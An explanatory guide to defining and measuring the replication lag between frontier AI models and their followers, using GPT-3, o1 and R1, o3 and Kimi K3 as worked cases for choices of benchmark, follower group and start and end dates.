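# How to define and measure the replication lag of an AI model

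## What replication lag is and why people measure it

Replication lag is the time between one developer showing that an AI model can do something and someone else having a model that can do the same. Most published figures are for one version of it, the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the billions of numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or modify it on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers often call a model open while keeping components other than the weights private. People can use a closed model only through its developer's product or programming interface, if at all.

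Published figures for the lag differ, even for a single model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran its own tests and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own test results as implying a lag of about two months.

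Both figures come from the same subtraction:

lag = end date − start date

Replication lag starts on a date set by the original, the model that first showed the capability, and ends on a date set by the follower, the model that matched it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 reached several of the test scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, so *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, measures the lag between the two releases as 4.3 months. The lag could instead start when OpenAI finished training o1-preview, and it could end when DeepSeek finished R1 or when an outsider first ran it.

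"Match" is just as open to interpretation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 across all subjects, which gives a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, it rates the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, which gives a lag of a little over four months.

Evaluators usually judge whether two models match by comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier of a group of models is the best score that any of them has reached by a given date, so closed and open models each have their own frontier. Models can also be compared by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make them, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Two models with similar benchmark performance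 can differ in training compute. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of models, estimates about 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro and, much more speculatively, nearly seven times as much for GPT-5.

### Three quantities under one name

OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, seven months later. People outside a handful of companies had to wait 23 months to get the weights of a comparable model, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica about as good as the original. Even then, researchers had to apply for access. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities in 2022, gives both figures, and both are correct measures of how long others took to catch up with GPT-3.

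The time until another developer builds a comparable model matters for competition, because it is how long the leader has no rival. The time until a comparable model's weights are public matters for everyone else, because after that the original developer can no longer control who uses the capability by choosing whom to serve and what to refuse. For GPT-3, the gap between the two was sixteen months, during which several companies had comparable models but almost nobody could download one.

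Most recent estimates instead measure how far behind, in time, the open frontier is from the closed one on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of it. The average gap was four months. This average does not track a single original model or a single follower. It also depends on how often open developers release, because the gap grows by a day every day between open releases and drops when the next strong open model arrives. The 23 months for GPT-3 and the four months for spring 2026 therefore measure different things, and do not show on their own that copying has become almost six times faster.

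Someone could set the end date even later, when an ordinary owner of a gaming computer can run a model with the capability. Weights of this size need a rack of expensive chips, so for some purposes the capability hasn't spread until then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes one from August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

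### Where the time goes

The time between an original model and its follower has three parts: the delay before anyone tries to replicate the original, the time spent working, and the delay between finishing the model and releasing it. Only the time spent working has much to do with difficulty, so a long lag does not necessarily mean the work was difficult.

GPT-3 shows how much the delay before trying can matter. Rethink Priorities judged that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but didn't because they had not yet seen how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Groups with less money were more often held back by compute, and waiting made training more affordable. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run of OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, against $12 million for GPT-3's, partly because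 Meta used chips up to six times more efficient. If a group waits two years for the price to fall, those two years count toward the lag even though they don't reflect any technical difficulty.

Developers also hold back finished models. According to the same case studies, OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, both partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. Gopher's seven-month lag is measured to the date when DeepMind produced the model. With the nine-month delay included, the lag from paper to paper would be at least sixteen months.

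The original's holding time pulls the other way, because it moves the start date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. The bookkeeping is simple:

lag between releases = lag between completions + follower's holding time − original's holding time

If a rival had finished an equally capable model and released it the same day, five months after GPT-4's release, the lag between releases would be five months. The lag between completions would be about twelve months, because GPT-4 was finished about seven months before its release. Both figures are correct, but a reader who wants to know how far behind the rival's engineers were needs the lag between completions, and outsiders can rarely get the dates for it.

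A short lag can mislead too. Two developers may have been working on the same idea all along, in which case the follower's work began before the original appeared and the lag measures little more than who finished first. (Rethink Priorities doubts that this played much of a part with GPT-3.)

### Gaps in months and gaps in points

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, you can measure the distance between two frontiers in two ways. The vertical gap is the difference in score on one date, and the horizontal gap is the difference in time at one level of capability. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on a benchmark on 1 January, and the closed frontier then rises by 2 points a month, reaching 72 on 1 July. That day, a company releases an open-weight model that scores 64, the highest of any open-weight model so far. The vertical gap is 8 points. The closed frontier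 reached 64 on 1 March, so the horizontal gap is four months.

If the frontier rises steadily, either gap gives the other:

gap in months = gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

The open model trails the closed frontier by 8 points, and the frontier gains 2 points a month, so the lag is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 months. If the frontier had been gaining 4 points a month, the same gap would have been a lag of 2 months, even though the open model was no closer in score. A lag that shrinks from one year to the next may therefore mean that followers have improved, or only that the leaders have sped up.

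The gap in score and the gap in time also leave very different impressions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) dates each open model by the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure. By that count GLM-5.2, with 51 points, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached its level in March. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points. The nine-point gap matters to someone choosing a model to use that week, while the gap in months matters to someone asking how long a closed developer keeps an advantage.

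Dividing the vertical gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the horizontal gap, because real frontiers advance in jumps. For early 2026, Epoch AI measured a vertical gap of 8 points and a horizontal gap of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The closed frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points correspond to a little over seven months, not four. Part of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for ties, which treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the horizontal gap rises to six months. The jumps probably account for much of the rest. When one closed model holds the top score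 for a while, Epoch AI counts from its last day on top, whereas someone measuring the gap on a chart would naturally count from its release.

### Who uses the figure

People who defend against misuse have the most urgent reason to measure the lag. When a closed model turns out to be good at finding and exploiting software flaws, its developer can monitor its use, block some requests and ban some users. Once an equally capable model has public weights, users can remove its safeguards and run unmonitored copies. Sites that host the files can take them down, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) regards this mainly as a barrier to casual malicious users and treats the sharing of weights as irreversible. The lag is the time defenders have before an equally capable open model appears. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute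 calls it "preparation time" and puts it at four to seven months for the open models it tested in 2026.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a similar idea, which she calls an adaptation buffer. She argues that a government might keep track of the few largest projects at the frontier, but any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so trying to keep a dangerous one scarce for good becomes more invasive and less effective. She would instead use the buffer to prepare, for example by improving security practices at infrastructure companies or working on vaccines and disease monitoring. Toner measures the buffer from an earlier point than most evaluators do, when people can clearly foresee a capability, so better forecasting is one way to lengthen it.

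Defenders want to know how long it will be until open models can do what the best closed models do today. Evaluators can only measure how long ago the best closed models could first do what open models do today. The two lags are the same if the pace of progress stays constant, which it may not. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

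A release date also doesn't show when attackers or defenders are ready. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between releases, the time an actor needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time until someone has carried out an attack or put a protection in place. Defenders, as well as attackers, may be waiting for an open model. The same paper cites an incident in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

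Replication lag matters to officials because it affects how many companies they have to deal with. Jack Clark observes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI policy depend on there being a small number of developers whose platforms a government can reach, which is no longer the case once strong weights are public. Governments also use lags to compare countries. CAISI's eight-month figure is formally the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* discusses V4 alongside estimates that the United States leads China by roughly seven months. A gap between countries equals the gap between closed and open models only as long as the best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are open. Both countries already have exceptions, since OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b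 in August 2025 and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through an interface.

Researchers also use replication lag to judge how much publishing a paper helps others replicate a model. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up the models that followed more than anything else did. But judging a decision to publish requires knowing what the lag would have been without the paper, which nobody can observe. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other within about six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months.

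## Deciding what counts as a replication

To measure replication lag, you have to decide which later model counts as a replication, and that depends on how much of the original it has to match. People have used the word both for rebuilding a model from its published description and for only training a small model to write in the same style. The claims below run from the most demanding to the least.

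| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Same recipe, rebuilt | Training records showing that the developer started from untrained weights and followed the original's design at about its size, plus similar scores on the same tests |
| Similar scale and results, different recipe | An estimate of training compute, plus similar scores across the original's whole range of abilities |
| Similar results from a smaller model | Similar scores across the whole range, including factual knowledge, which small models have less room to store |
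| One ability matched | Similar scores on several tests of that ability, using questions the follower has not trained on |
| Outputs imitated | Blind comparisons in which people rate the two models' answers as equally good |

A reproduction is full if someone independently builds a comparable model, either by rebuilding the original's recipe or by reaching similar results at similar scale another way. Anything less is a partial reproduction. A small model that matches all of the original's results may matter more in practice, since more people can run it, but it is weaker evidence that its developer could have trained the original.

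### Which models followed GPT-3

Ben Cottier, who wrote the GPT-3 case studies for Rethink Priorities, used a loose standard and a strict one. He called a model GPT-3-like if it was dense (all its parameters are active for every input), learned by predicting the next piece of text, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He called a model a replication only if its developers trained it from scratch with an identical architecture and it performed within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He describes the 2% as somewhat arbitrary.

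He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven were GPT-3-like, and the other two were clearly less capable but interesting for other reasons. A wider search found thirteen GPT-3-like models by September 2022, from companies including Google, Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Israel's AI21 Labs. Most came from what he calls incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model. Nine such models appeared before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available.

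Gopher wasn't a replication in this strict sense, because its architecture is different. The lag was seven months to Gopher and 23 months to OPT-175B, which had to be both a deliberate copy and public. The 16-month difference doesn't show how much of the extra wait was due to each requirement.

Compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by finding people with the right expertise. Data and ideas mattered much less, since data was cheap by comparison and developers had published most of the ideas. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B, including failed runs and preliminary experiments. With a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. A budget of about $10 million could partly make up for inexperience by letting a team afford more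 mistakes, so about four people with two years of combined experience in training large models would have been enough.

Both obstacles apply to training a large model from scratch. A team that starts from someone else's weights avoids most of the cost and much of the difficulty, so the cheap reproductions that small groups announce are usually partial.

### How a stricter definition lengthens the lag

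EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3 and released successively larger models. Meta then released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3's full size. The lag behind GPT-3 could be measured from several dates, and the lags here start from the publication of its paper in May 2020.

| Model | Released | Parameters, as a share of GPT-3's | Lag if it counts |
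|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.5% | 10 months |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 3% | 12 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 11% | 20 months |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 100% | 23 months |

All four share GPT-3's general design, and researchers could download the weights of each, though Meta required an application. If any open model of GPT-3's kind counts, the lag ends with GPT-Neo, after ten months. It is more than twice as long if the model must also match GPT-3's size. An even stricter definition, which requires a model that is uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and that anyone can download immediately, gives no end date. Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that no such model existed on 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3.

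GPT-NeoX-20B narrowly fails to count as GPT-3-like. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, present it as the largest dense model with public weights that they knew of. Training it took an estimated 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 7% below the threshold, and such estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two. Cottier's database of the same models words the definition differently, requiring training compute "comparable to or greater than" GPT-3's. GPT-NeoX-20B used a little under a third of GPT-3's compute, so a reader could reasonably decide either way.

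A compute threshold can also exclude a model that is as good as the original. In March 2022, DeepMind published a more efficient way to divide compute between a model's size and its training data. Rethink Priorities estimates that this cut the compute needed to train an equivalent of GPT-3 to about a third, or roughly 10^23 FLOP. That is right at the threshold, so any further gain in efficiency would push an equally capable model below it. A compute threshold is therefore a poor test of who has a given capability, though it is a reasonable way to identify who can train at a given scale.

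### The cheap reproductions of o1 and R1

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training settings, so others could try to rebuild the model. But it didn't publish the method behind o1, its series of models that reason at length before answering, so outsiders could only try to match o1's results. Many early attempts focused on mathematics.

In January 2025, *Sky-T1*, from the NovaSky team at UC Berkeley, presented a model that cost less than $450 to train and that the team described as on par with o1-preview. The team started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with no special training in reasoning, and trained it on 17,000 worked solutions. The solutions came mostly from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model, which the team considered already comparable to o1-preview. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in a tidier format. The $450 covered 19 hours of training but not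 the development of those three models.

Later that month, in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They tested the resulting model, s1-32B, and the Qwen model themselves, and took the other scores below from developers' reports. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

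| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1-32B | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

On mathematics, s1-32B beat o1-preview and Sky-T1 came close. But their MATH-500 scores are weak evidence, because the ordinary Qwen model was already within two points of o1-preview before it was trained to reason. On science questions, s1-32B and Sky-T1 were both at least 13 points behind. They matched o1-preview only in mathematics, and the lag depends on which ability is measured. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test, QwQ-32B-Preview had passed o1-preview by November 2024, after about two and a half months. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, even R1 fell slightly short, so none of these models ends the lag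 if a follower has to reach the same score.

Muennighoff and colleagues also wanted to reproduce the way o1's scores rise when it spends longer on a problem. Their method either cuts off the model's reasoning at a limit or adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so that it continues. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the rise comes from the cutting off. A model does worse if you stop it early, so its scores go up as the limit loosens. Models like o1 and R1 instead learned during training to use extra time to do better than they otherwise could. Adding "Wait" raised s1-32B's AIME score from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems.

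Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a report on how it made the model, so outsiders could test the method. DeepSeek had trained a variant called R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the researchers claimed to have replicated R1 itself for under $30.

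If TinyZero counted as a replication of R1, the lag would be at most four days, since DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and TinyZero was online by 24 January. Pan claimed only that his team had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". TinyZero is good evidence that the training method works for outsiders on a small model and a narrow task. It also has an advantage over Sky-T1 and s1, because its model learned by trying problems itself instead of copying another model's reasoning. But it started from Alibaba's weights, and it doesn't show that the team could build a model with R1's range of abilities.

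Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) is an attempt to fully reproduce DeepSeek's R1 in three planned steps. The first was to copy the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning that it trained them on R1's outputs. The second was to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require new datasets, and the third was to go from a base model to a finished reasoning model. Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025, four months after R1's release, with a 7-billion-parameter model that scores about the same as DeepSeek's equivalent on three of four tests and lower on MATH-500.

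By May 2026 the project still hadn't announced completing either of the other steps. Its lag for a full reproduction of R1 is therefore censored, meaning we know only that it is at least about sixteen months. That minimum tells us little about how hard the work is, because the project's last announcement was in May 2025 and the team may have stopped working on it.

### What imitation can copy

In early 2023 many people thought that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations'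 answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same imitations were no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. After training on the most data, 98% of their answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%, and they usually used lists where ChatGPT did. Crowd workers without expert knowledge often couldn't tell that a confident answer was wrong.

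Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues generated about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained models on those alone. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, whereas training on general conversations had lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers concluded that a modest amount of imitation mainly brings out knowledge already in the model, and that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

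Distillation has become far more effective since then, partly because open developers built better base models. The training material also changed, from finished answers to long worked reasoning. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples from R1. According to scores collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, the distilled model reached 72.6 on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, against 26.7 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 79.8 for R1. Distillation therefore closed about 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 on that exam. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled model scored 62.1, which closed 58% of the gap.

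These results fit the 2023 paper's explanation better than its pessimistic title. For s1-32B, 1,000 examples worked about as well as 59,000, and an automatic grader judged only 54% of the smaller set's answers correct. The Qwen model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from those examples. More likely, it already knew the mathematics and learned to work through problems at length. So whether distillation closes a gap depends on how much the base model already knows, and on whether the ability relies more on method or on knowledge.

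### Whether distillation counts

Distillation counts as replication when measuring how soon a capability spreads, but not when measuring what outsiders can build from a paper alone. A hospital defending its network against an attacker who uses an open-weight model faces the same threat whether the model's developer worked out the training method or copied another model's answers. But a developer who copies answers needs more than the paper, because the training data has to come from the original model or another close to it.

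When a follower replicates a model through distillation, the lag also depends on access, because the follower needs to use the original to collect its outputs. The original's developer can lengthen the lag by restricting access or hiding the model's reasoning. If developers start to do this, lags measured when copying was easy will underestimate future ones. A short lag from distillation also doesn't mean that the follower is about to take the lead. Gudibande and colleagues argue that the original's abilities roughly limit an imitation's, although Hugging Face reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's programming solutions can outperform R1 on a set of very hard olympiad problems.

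In 2026 the argument is mainly about Chinese open-weight models. In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company says changes to architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than its predecessor at turning compute into capability. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi argues that distillation from Anthropic's Claude models clearly explains some of K3's gains, but nowhere near all of them. He attributes many of them to K3's size, and notes that its preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

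The different stages of K3's training may have different lags. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or reasoner. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi cites, puts the quality of K3's pretraining about eight months behind the frontier. thezvi thinks the post-training is closer, at least partly because of distillation, and gives a median guess of six months for the model as a whole. If both are right, six months is the lag to use for when the capability spread, while something nearer eight is better for estimating how far Moonshot could get without copying.

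People also disagree about what to infer from K3's weaknesses. One security tester found that it did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, which was surprising for a model so good at programming. One possible explanation is that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refuses many requests related to hacking, and so got few examples of hacking. But the person who suggested this thought it more likely that open models are worse at reasoning. K3 also did about as well as GPT-5.5 on another private security test. We can't tell from patterns like these how much a developer copied. Better evidence would come from the follower's training data, or from the original developer's records of who queried its model and how much.

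When there is enough evidence to tell which followers were distilled, it makes sense to report two lags, one that includes them and one that doesn't. If the evidence is too weak for that, as with K3, the model is better labelled "distillation likely, extent unknown", because counting it as an independent replication could make the lag that excludes distilled models look too short.

### Which groups to compare

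GPT-3's replication lag depends on which followers count. It is seven months (DeepMind) if any other laboratory counts, and 23 months (Meta) if the model's weights must be downloadable. If the follower must be Chinese, the lag may be about sixteen months, since Inspur announced Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. Yuan 1.0 used slightly more training compute than GPT-3, but that alone doesn't prove it was as capable.

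The table takes an original from OpenAI, closed and American, and shows which recent models could count as its follower.

| Model | Open against closed | China against the US | Any second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, closed) | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, closed) | No | No | Yes |

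The choice of groups doesn't matter for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which qualifies in every column, but it does for gpt-oss-120b. When OpenAI published that model's weights, it gave everyone permanent access to a capability, but no one had replicated anything. Rethink Priorities calls this open publication and treats it separately from replication. Qwen3-Max, by contrast, can show that a Chinese company has caught up with some American model, even though the public can't download its weights.

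The lag of open models and the lag of Chinese models can also diverge over time. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the best open models would fall further behind the best closed ones even if Chinese models kept improving at the same pace. If OpenAI published a much stronger successor to gpt-oss-120b, the gap between open and closed models would shrink immediately, but the gap between China and the US would stay the same.

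## Choosing the start and end dates

To measure the lag, you need a date for both the original and the follower, and every model has several possible dates. A developer can finish training a model months before announcing it, then give access to a few testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone. The lag can start at any of these events, listed roughly in the order they happen.

| Start event | What changes on that date |
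|---|---|
| Training finished | The developer has the capability, though outsiders usually don't know |
| Announcement | Rivals learn that the capability is possible |
| Paper | Rivals can read about the method, if the developer describes it |
| Limited preview | A few chosen outsiders can use the model |
| Paid access | Accepted customers can test the model and collect its outputs |
| General access | Anyone can sign up and do the same |
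| Weights | Anyone can run and modify the model itself |

The usual choices for the end date are the follower's announcement, the start of hosted access (when people can use it on the developer's servers), the release of its weights and the first independent test. The announcement is the weakest choice, because only the developer has checked the claim by then. An independent test is the best evidence of a match, but its date is a poor choice because it depends on how busy the testers are. It makes more sense to use the test to decide whether the follower matches, and to use the date people could first use the follower as the end date.

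These are the most useful pairs of events.

| Start | End | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original's training finished | Follower's training finished | How far behind are the follower's engineers? |
| Announcement | Announcement | How long was the first developer alone in claiming the capability? |
| Announcement | Independent test | How long was it before an outsider confirmed that someone had caught up? |
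| Paper | Weights | How long did it take to turn a published description into a model that others can run? |
| Limited preview | Weights | How long do defenders with early access have before anyone can run an unmonitored copy? |
| Paid access | Hosted access | How long do customers have only one supplier? |
| General access | Weights | How long does the public have to go through a developer to use the capability? |
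| Original's weights | Follower's weights | Did anyone replicate the model before its developer gave it away? |

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it was worried about misuse. On 22 August two graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published OpenGPT-2, their own model of the same size. OpenAI released the weights of its full version on 5 November.

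If OpenGPT-2 counts as a match, the lag is 189 days from the announcement of GPT-2 and minus 75 days from the release of its full-size weights. The second figure is negative because people could download the replica 75 days before the original. OpenAI released the full-size model 264 days after announcing it, but the replica meant the public waited only 189 days for a model of this kind. The shorter figure is the right one for judging what OpenAI achieved by holding the model back.

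If nobody had replicated GPT-2 by 5 November, we would have learned little from a later copy about how the capability spread, because people could have downloaded the original.

For GPT-3, the start date matters even more. OpenAI published the paper on 28 May 2020 but kept a waiting list for access to the model until 18 November 2021. Meta released OPT-175B on 2 May 2022. The lag to OPT-175B is 704 days (about 23 months) from the paper and 165 days (a little over five months) from general access. Rethink Priorities found that OpenAI delayed the paper by about four months, so the lag is about 27 months from when OpenAI could have published.

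The five-month figure measures the gap for an ordinary user, who could sign up for GPT-3 in November 2021 and had no alternative with downloadable weights until the following May. It doesn't show how hard the model was to replicate, because Meta was working from OpenAI's published description and could start before OpenAI removed the waiting list. General access would be a more natural start date for a follower that learned from GPT-3's outputs.

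The end date is also debatable, because researchers had to apply for access to OPT-175B. In its table of models, Epoch AI dates the weights of BLOOM-176B, a model of about the same size from an international research project, to 6 July 2022. If the end event is the release of weights that people could download without applying, and BLOOM-176B was good enough to count as a replication, the lag measured from the paper grows to 25 months.

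### o3 and the dates of versions

OpenAI announced o3, its second series of reasoning models, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The first open-weight model to score higher on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined measure of capability, is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. It scored 148.2, compared with 147.3 for o3.

| Start event for o3 | Days to Kimi K2.5 | Lag |
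|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 403 | 13.2 months |
| Release, 16 April 2025 | 286 | 9.4 months |

The choice between these two dates changes the lag by almost four months, which is as long as the average gap Epoch AI measured for early 2026.

An earlier open model, DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, may also have matched o3. DeepSeek released it on 1 December 2025, but the table has no ECI score for it. If it would score above o3, the lag would be 11.4 months from o3's announcement or 7.5 months from o3's release.

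A bigger problem with the 13.2-month figure is that it combines the date of one model with the score of another. OpenAI previewed one version of o3 in December and released a different version in April, and the ECI score of 147.3 belongs to the April version. A lag based on that score should therefore start in April. Starting in December would require the preview's own results and a follower that matches them.

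Mistakes like this are easy to make because databases often group several versions of a model under one name. Epoch AI's table has one column for when a model was first published and another for when each version came out, and in three cases picking the wrong column would badly distort the lag:

- Google first presented Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. The version from that month has an ECI score of 127.8, and the version from 24 September scores 132.8. Pairing the later score with the earlier date would credit Google with that level of capability more than seven months too soon.
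- Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November 2024, but the publication date in the table is 6 March 2025, the day after the release of the finished QwQ-32B. On the AIME mathematics exam, where QwQ-32B-Preview passed o1-preview, the lag would grow from two and a half months to nearly six.
- For GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI published in March 2021, the version date is 30 March 2023. That is probably when someone last updated the files. It would turn a ten-month lag behind GPT-3 into one of 34 months.

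The version date is right in the first two cases and the publication date is right in the third, so no rule about which column to use will work for every model. The safest approach is to identify the exact version the testers scored and look up its date in the developer's announcement.

### When an open model becomes open

Developers increasingly announce an open-weight model and offer it through their own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its website and programming interface on 16 July 2026, and its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. Two days after the launch, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) already called Kimi K3 the largest open-source model in the world. But other developers couldn't yet inspect it, modify it or run it themselves,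 as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out.

Kimi K3's weights were released on schedule. Willison's (2026) link-blog post *27th July 2026* recorded that they were on Hugging Face that day. The model's lag behind any original is therefore eleven days longer when measured to the release of its weights than to the start of hosted access.

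An independent test fell between the two. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, scored 24%. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. Testing a model through someone else's service gives earlier results, but they are sometimes less complete.

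If the concern is misuse, the release of the weights is usually the right end event, because until then the developer can block dangerous requests. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because the institutes found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Attackers could therefore have used it for such work as soon as they had access to the hosted model, although Moonshot could still monitor their use and close their accounts.

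Even after the weights are out, some users may have to wait. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the page that hosts the weights, covers companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Internal use is exempt. A hospital could run the model for its own staff from 27 July, while customers of a large cloud provider may have had to wait for their provider to sign an agreement. (An attacker is unlikely to care about the licence.)

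TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported on 17 August that the Chinese developer Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights two weeks after launch, following more safety evaluation. Outsiders could test the hosted model in the meantime. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had scored GLM-5.3 by 18 August, when the weights were still private.

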